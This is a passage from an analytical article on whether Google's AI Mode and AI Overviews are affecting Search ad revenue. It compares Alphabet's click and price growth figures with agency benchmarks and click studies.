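Schindler's case for a recovery was that many AI Mode queries are "upper funnel", meaning that they come when someone is still working out what to buy. He said this let Google capture new and valuable commercial interest. Ehsan pointed out that such searches usually lead to fewer direct sales, so advertisers may pay less until Google can show that the ads work. For example, someone who asks AI Mode in March which family cars suit a narrow garage may buy one in June after several more searches. A dealer who credits the sale to the last ad clicked will undervalue the ad shown with the first search.

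### More ads in AI Mode

Two days after the call, an X user posted a screenshot of Google's search bar without its AI Mode button. Rijo examined whether Google was retreating from AI Mode because it earned too little, and found no good evidence of this. The user still had AI Mode on other machines and in other sessions, and he called the change a test. Search Engine Roundtable could not reproduce the change. Some later reports still presented the test as fact, and one headline linked it to the fall in Alphabet's shares.

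Google had also changed how users reach AI Mode many times before. In June 2025 it tested a button in the search bar on its home page, and that December it tested a direct route from AI Overviews to AI Mode on phones. A button missing from one browser session is therefore weak evidence of a change in strategy, even though the timing is suggestive.

Google's announcements point the other way. On the October call, Schindler said Google would expand ads in AI Mode to international markets and introduce "multi-turn" ads in the United States. According to Abu-Fadel, these can appear during a longer conversation, so Google has more than one chance to show an ad to a person who asks five questions about kitchen flooring. Rijo counted ten more countries with AI Mode ads that week.

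The Register reported that Google had previously tested these ads only in the United States. If so, AI Mode had run abroad for about a year without ads, and Google lost all the revenue from every ordinary search with ads that AI Mode displaced there. Suppose that half of AI Mode's searches are American and earn 40% as much as ordinary ones, while the other half earn nothing. AI Mode searches then earn 20% as much on average, so Google loses revenue if more than a fifth of them displace ordinary ones. That could easily happen even if, as Schindler said, most AI Mode queries are additional.

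It also means that Google can narrow the gap by showing ads where there were none, without first developing better ones. The added revenue depends on which countries come first and how many local advertisers are ready to bid. The expansion came almost a month into the fourth quarter, for which Ashkenazi had already warned of another hard comparison. AI Mode could therefore earn more per search that quarter while Search growth slows again.

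## What ad clicks, prices and outside measurements show

Growth in Search revenue can ease because ad clicks grow more slowly or because their prices do, and Alphabet reports the two separately in its quarterly filings. Click growth held at 13% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, while price growth slowed. In the third quarter, click growth fell to 8% and price growth picked up slightly. The two slowdowns therefore probably had different causes, and Google's explanation in October is a poor guide to the second-quarter slowdown.

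### Seven quarters of clicks and prices

Paid clicks grew by only 2% in the first quarter of 2025, and most of the growth in revenue came from a 7% rise in cost-per-click (Alphabet, 2025). In the second quarter, clicks grew by 4% and cost-per-click by 8% (Alphabet, 2025). By the third quarter, clicks were growing as fast as cost-per-click (Alphabet, *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q*, 2025). In the first quarter of 2026, clicks grew by 13% and cost-per-click by 5% (Alphabet, 2026). The latest figures come from *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), which cites the third-quarter filing.

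| Quarter | Paid clicks | Cost-per-click | The two multiplied | Search revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | +2% | +7% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| Q2 2025 | +4% | +8% | 12.3% | 11.7% |
| Q3 2025 | +7% | +7% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Q4 2025 | about +11% | about +5% | – | 16.7% |
| Q1 2026 | +13% | +5% | 18.7% | 19.1% |
| Q2 2026 | +13% | +3% | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Q3 2026 | +8% | +4% | 12.3% | 12.0% |

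For the third quarter of 2026, 1.08 × 1.04 = 1.123, or growth of 12.3%, close to the actual 12.0%. Rounding can explain the small gaps in the table, and so can brand advertising, which adds revenue without clicks.

The fourth quarter of 2025 is an estimate. In its annual report, Alphabet gave rates only for the whole year, 6% for clicks and 7% for prices. If the four quarters were equal in size, click growth in the fourth was:

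4 × 6 − (2 + 4 + 7) = 11%

The published rates are rounded, so the true figure could be between about 9% and 14%. Dividing revenue growth by the 11% estimate gives price growth of about 5% (1.167 ÷ 1.11 = 1.05).

Search revenue growth accelerated between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026 entirely because ad clicks grew faster. Click growth rose from 2% to 13%, while price growth fell from 7% to 5%. AI Mode launched and expanded worldwide over the same period, so if it took ad clicks away from ordinary results pages, Google gained many more elsewhere.

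### Prices slowed in the second quarter

Slower click growth can account for very little of the second-quarter easing. Second-quarter price growth rounds to 3%, so it was below 3.5%, and clicks must have grown by at least 12.8% to produce the reported revenue (1.168 ÷ 1.035 = 1.128). First-quarter click growth rounds to 13%, so it was below 13.5%. Click growth therefore fell by at most about 0.7 percentage points between the two quarters, and it may not have fallen at all.

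A shrinking currency gain would produce this pattern, because exchange rates affect the price of a click in dollars but not the number of clicks. Subtracting the company-wide currency effect from price growth gives:

first quarter: 5 − 3.3 = 1.7%

second quarter: 3 − 0.8 = 2.2%

On this estimate, prices excluding currency rose by about 2% in both quarters.

The filings also contain some direct evidence that exchange rates affected Search and not just Alphabet as a whole. In the first-quarter filing, Alphabet attributed higher Search revenue to growth in searches, advertiser spending and better ad formats, and added that exchange rates had helped. In the second-quarter filing, it gave the same reasons but left out exchange rates. Alphabet did not publish the size of the exchange-rate effect on Search in either filing.

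Ad clicks grew at a steady rate, which is evidence against a shift from ordinary results to AI Mode as a major cause of the second-quarter easing. AI Mode showed few ads, so click growth should have slowed if many people had moved to it.

The total number of clicks could still hide some displacement. Google may have lost clicks to AI Mode and gained as many by showing ads on a larger number of ordinary searches. Clicks on cheaper AI Mode ads could also replace ordinary ad clicks without changing the total. If 100 clicks cost $2 each and three are replaced by AI Mode clicks at $1, the count is still 100, but the average price falls by 1.5%. Google was still testing most of its AI Mode ads that quarter, so any effect of this kind was probably small.

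### Clicks slowed in the third quarter

Click growth fell by five points in the third quarter, while price growth rose from 3% to 4%. That is surprising if currency was the largest driver of the slowdown, as Schindler said in October. The currency effect changed by 0.8 to 1.6 points between the two quarters, which by itself should have cut price growth to about 2%. Schindler could still be right, but only if something else raised price growth by about two points.

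Amazon's withdrawal from Google's shopping auctions may partly explain the slowdown. Amazon stopped bidding in late July 2025, and click prices eased for other retailers, as Search Engine Land's *Google Search rebounds as Amazon steps back* (2025) reported. Amazon's absence would have held down price growth until August 2026, when the year-earlier prices were already lower. The *Digital Ads Benchmark Report Q3 2026* (2026), from the large US marketing agency Tinuiti, found that price growth had rebounded in several advertising channels that quarter.

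The harder comparison accounts for much of the slowdown in clicks. Click growth in the year-earlier quarter had risen from 4% to 7%, the same three points that Ashkenazi cited for Search revenue. Multiplying the growth rates for the two years gives:

first quarter: 1.02 × 1.13 = 1.153

second quarter: 1.04 × 1.13 = 1.175

third quarter: 1.07 × 1.08 = 1.156

By this measure, the second quarter was the strongest of the three for clicks. Two-year growth then fell by about two percentage points, but because the published rates are rounded, the actual fall could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly four points.

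Displacement, weaker demand from advertisers or a decision by Google to show fewer ads would each explain the fall in clicks. The rise in prices helps distinguish between them. Prices tend to fall when demand weakens, because fewer advertisers bid, and to rise when the same advertisers compete for fewer ad places. Displacement should reduce clicks and raise prices, as happened here, because it moves searches from pages with several ads to answers with few or none.

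A change in who was advertising could have the same result. Suppose Google sells 90 clicks at $2 and 10 at $0.50, and shops selling phone cases buy the cheaper ones. It earns $185, or $1.85 a click. If those shops buy half as many clicks, Google sells 95 clicks for $182.50, or $1.92 each. Clicks have fallen by 5% and the average price has risen by about 4%, though no advertiser pays more per click. The Asia-Pacific retailers that cut their advertising after the EU's customs change may well have been buying cheap clicks.

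Google said searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years. If searches grew by more than the 8% growth in paid clicks, people clicked on fewer ads per search than a year earlier. For example, if searches grew by 12%, paid clicks per search would have fallen by 3.6% (1.08 ÷ 1.12 = 0.964). Additional AI Mode searches with few ads would also lower this average.

### What the click count leaves out

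Paid clicks also cover Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play, so faster growth in app advertising on Google Play could hide a slowdown on the search pages. Alphabet does not report AI Mode clicks separately. It also occasionally changes how it counts clicks, according to its filings.

In July 2025, when ad clicks had grown by only 4%, Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked about clicks and prices. Schindler replied that Google did not run its business to meet targets for either and advised against drawing broad conclusions, according to a summary of the call by VectorShift. His caution is reasonable because revenue can rise while clicks fall. If Google replaces two poorly matched ads that get three clicks in total at $1 each with one better ad that gets two clicks at $2 each, clicks fall by a third but revenue rises from $3 to $4. Likewise, click growth of 13% doesn't prove that AI answers left ad clicks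 unharmed.

### What advertisers paid

Agencies and software firms that manage search ads publish averages from their clients' accounts. Readers can check Alphabet's figures against these averages, but the firms sell services to advertisers and stand to gain from the advice that follows from their data.

Tinuiti's benchmarks draw on anonymized data from ad programs worth over $4 billion a year. They include only programs that stayed active with a consistent strategy, and they normally compare the same clients in both years, according to Tinuiti's *Digital Ads Benchmark Report Q4 2025*. This comparison leaves out new advertisers, who add to Google's revenue. Tinuiti's platform comparisons cover US spending, so changes in the value of the dollar should hardly affect them.

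Search Engine Land's *Google search ad clicks hit five-year high as Q4 spend rises 13%* gives Tinuiti's results for the end of 2025, and Search Engine Journal (2026) gives several of Tinuiti's results for 2026. Karooya reports click growth for the second quarter. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Quarter | Alphabet: clicks | Tinuiti: clicks | Alphabet: price | Tinuiti: price | Tinuiti: spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
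| Q3 2025 | +7% | +11% | +7% | −1% | +10% |
| Q4 2025 | about +11% | +13% | about +5% | slightly down | +13% |
| Q1 2026 | +13% | +14% | +5% | – | – |
| Q2 2026 | +13% | +13% | +3% | +1% | almost +14% |
| Q3 2026 | +8% | – | +4% | – | "roughly steady" growth |

Both sets of figures show clicks driving growth through the second quarter of 2026. Tinuiti's numbers probably overstate Google's click growth somewhat because of Amazon's exit. If Amazon had been buying 10 of every 100 clicks and other retailers took over all 10, their clicks would rise by 11%, but Google's total would not change. Google Shopping clicks for Tinuiti's clients were still up 19% that quarter at slightly lower prices, and Amazon was still absent from the auctions Tinuiti tracked.

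Tinuiti's data also suggest that currency was not the only cause of the second-quarter slowdown. Its clients' US spending on Google search grew more slowly than in the first quarter, which exchange rates can't explain. Tinuiti's *Digital Ads Benchmark Report* (2026) pointed to stronger year-earlier comparisons. But the slowdown in spending seems to have been slight, since click growth fell only from 14% to 13%.

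These clients' growth in the second quarter of 2026 was measured against a much stronger year-earlier quarter. Their spending had grown by 9% in the first quarter of 2025 and 15% in the second, according to Search Engine Journal. Spending in the second quarter of 2026 was about 31% higher than two years earlier (1.15 × 1.14 = 1.311). Two-year growth would have been higher in the first quarter of 2026 only if spending had risen by more than 20% from a year earlier (1.311 ÷ 1.09 = 1.203). With clicks up 14%, prices would have had to rise by more than 5%, which is unlikely given that MediaPost's *Microsoft Sees Paid-Search Ad Media Buys Rise* (2026) described Google's price growth as weak in recent quarters.

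Search Engine Journal argued that harder comparisons don't fully explain the slowdown, because advantages such as Amazon's exit had become part of the baseline. But Amazon's exit didn't enter the baseline for year-over-year growth until late July 2026, after the second quarter had ended, so the argument fits the third quarter better.

In the third quarter, Tinuiti's clients increased their Google search spending at about the same rate as before, while Alphabet's Search growth fell by almost five points. The slowdown may therefore have come mostly from outside Tinuiti's sample, for example from exchange rates, Asia-Pacific retailers, or countries where AI Mode had carried no ads. But Tinuiti's year-earlier comparison had become easier, since spending had grown by only 10% in the same quarter of 2025. If growth stayed near 14%, the two-year growth rate fell from 31% to about 25%. This is a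 rough estimate, because it multiplies rates from two reports that may cover different sets of clients. Still, Tinuiti's figures don't rule out a slowdown in US search advertising.

Amazon also moved its Prime Day sale from July in 2025 to June in 2026, which complicates the comparison. If rival retailers moved their promotions to match, some ad clicks on Google would have shifted from the third quarter to the second, making the second quarter look stronger and the third weaker.

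### Disagreement over prices

Skai, which sells ad management software, gives a very different account. Its *Ad spend rises across every channel in Q2 2026* (2026) reports that clients spent 17% more on paid search in the second quarter, as prices rose and growth in clicks was limited. Its *Q2 2026 Quarterly Trends Report* (2026) adds that the price of a search click nearly doubled in two years after staying flat for five. Skai attributes this to AI answers, which it says take away cheap informational clicks and leave advertisers competing for the rest.

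Skai's sample is large, covering about 10 billion clicks and $10 billion of spending over five quarters in several countries. Most of its comparisons include only advertisers that spent consistently throughout. But its prices are hard to reconcile with Alphabet's. Google's average cost-per-click rose by about 11% over the two years to the second quarter of 2026 (1.08 × 1.03 = 1.112), far less than a doubling.

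Part of the gap may come from other search engines, since Skai reports on paid search as a whole. Tinuiti's clients paid 19% more per click on Microsoft's ads in the second quarter and spent 7% more, which implies about 10% fewer clicks. But Google is so much larger that Microsoft could hardly account for a near doubling. Skai's clients may also bid on more valuable searches than the average Google advertiser does.

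Google's Network business is an example of a shrinking supply of ad space. In the second quarter of 2026, Google showed 12% fewer ads on partner sites and charged 13% more for each, so revenue barely changed (0.88 × 1.13 = 0.994). On Search, clicks rose much more and prices rose only slightly, so Skai's explanation fits Search poorly that quarter. It fits the third quarter better, when click growth slowed and price growth picked up, but even then clicks were up 8% from a year earlier.

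Optmyzr's *The State of Google Ads Q2 2026 Benchmark Report* (2026) similarly claims that AI Overviews are reducing the space for ads and raising prices. Optmyzr sells ad-management software, and advertisers facing higher prices have more reason to buy it. Skai's customers also use its software for social and retail advertising, which its report presents as better value. Tinuiti has the opposite incentive, because it manages search budgets and benefits when clients keep spending. It wrote in its third-quarter summary that AI had "yet to blunt" the opportunities on established platforms.

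### Ads and links beside AI Overviews

None of these benchmarks separates pages with an AI Overview from pages without one. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) used automated searches to examine Overviews directly. It focused on trending queries, many of which are probably about news and attract few advertisers, so its sample is a poor guide to the commercial searches that earn Google most of its ad revenue. It also checked webpages for ads, which is relevant to websites' income.

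Research on clicks has mostly looked at ordinary links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed the browsing of 900 US adults for a month and collected the results pages for their Google searches on 10 and 11 April 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after visiting a page with an Overview. Search Engine Journal attributes the same click figures to the Pew Research Center and adds that 1% of visits led to a click on a source cited in the Overview.

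Even if Overviews caused the whole difference, they would have reduced clicks across all searches by about 8%, much less than half. They would have removed seven clicks per 100 visits on 18% of searches, or about 1.3 clicks per 100 searches overall, compared with the 15 that people would have made without them. Overviews have spread since April 2025, which would make the loss larger.

The study cannot show how much of the difference Overviews caused, as its authors acknowledge, because Google chooses which searches get one. An invented example shows how misleading the comparison could be. Suppose people click on a result in 5% of factual searches and 20% of shopping searches, and Overviews have no effect on either. Google shows Overviews on 80 of 100 factual searches and 20 of 100 shopping searches. The click rates are then:

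with an Overview: (80 × 5% + 20 × 20%) ÷ 100 = 8%

without an Overview: (20 × 5% + 80 × 20%) ÷ 100 = 17%

The rate is less than half as high on pages with Overviews, although the Overviews had no effect on it. The timing also adds some error, because the researchers collected the pages after the month of browsing had begun. A page could have had an Overview in April that the user never saw, or lacked one that the user did see.

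Ahrefs, which sells software for improving search rankings, estimated that in December 2025 the top-ranking page got 58% fewer clicks when an Overview was present. PPC Land noted that this was up from 34.5% in April. The estimate is again a correlation, and it covers only the top unpaid link.

Ads could fare better or worse than unpaid links. A person who leaves after reading the Overview never sees the ads lower down. But an Overview can also push unpaid links down the page while an ad stays above it, giving the ad a larger share of the remaining clicks. Google's ad clicks were growing by 13% in the first half of 2026, while studies reported falling clicks on unpaid links. This is evidence against assuming that ads lose clicks at the same rate, but it doesn't show that people switched from links to ads.

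### What would isolate the cause

Google could settle whether AI answers reduce its ad revenue by hiding them from a randomly chosen group of users, a test it could run far more easily than anyone else. To estimate the total revenue lost, it would have to count all of each person's searches over several weeks, because someone who doesn't click an ad after seeing an AI answer may click one the next day.

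*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) examines how AI Overviews affect Wikipedia traffic, and it comes closer to a causal estimate than the click studies. But Wikipedia mostly answers factual questions, which rarely attract advertisers, so its traffic could fall sharply without any change in Google's ad revenue.

Google has responded to the click studies mainly by citing total clicks. In July 2026, Pichai said AI features in Search were sending billions of clicks to websites every week. His figure doesn't contradict the studies, because total clicks can be very large even if people click less often after each search. It also covers visits to websites in general and doesn't count ad clicks separately.
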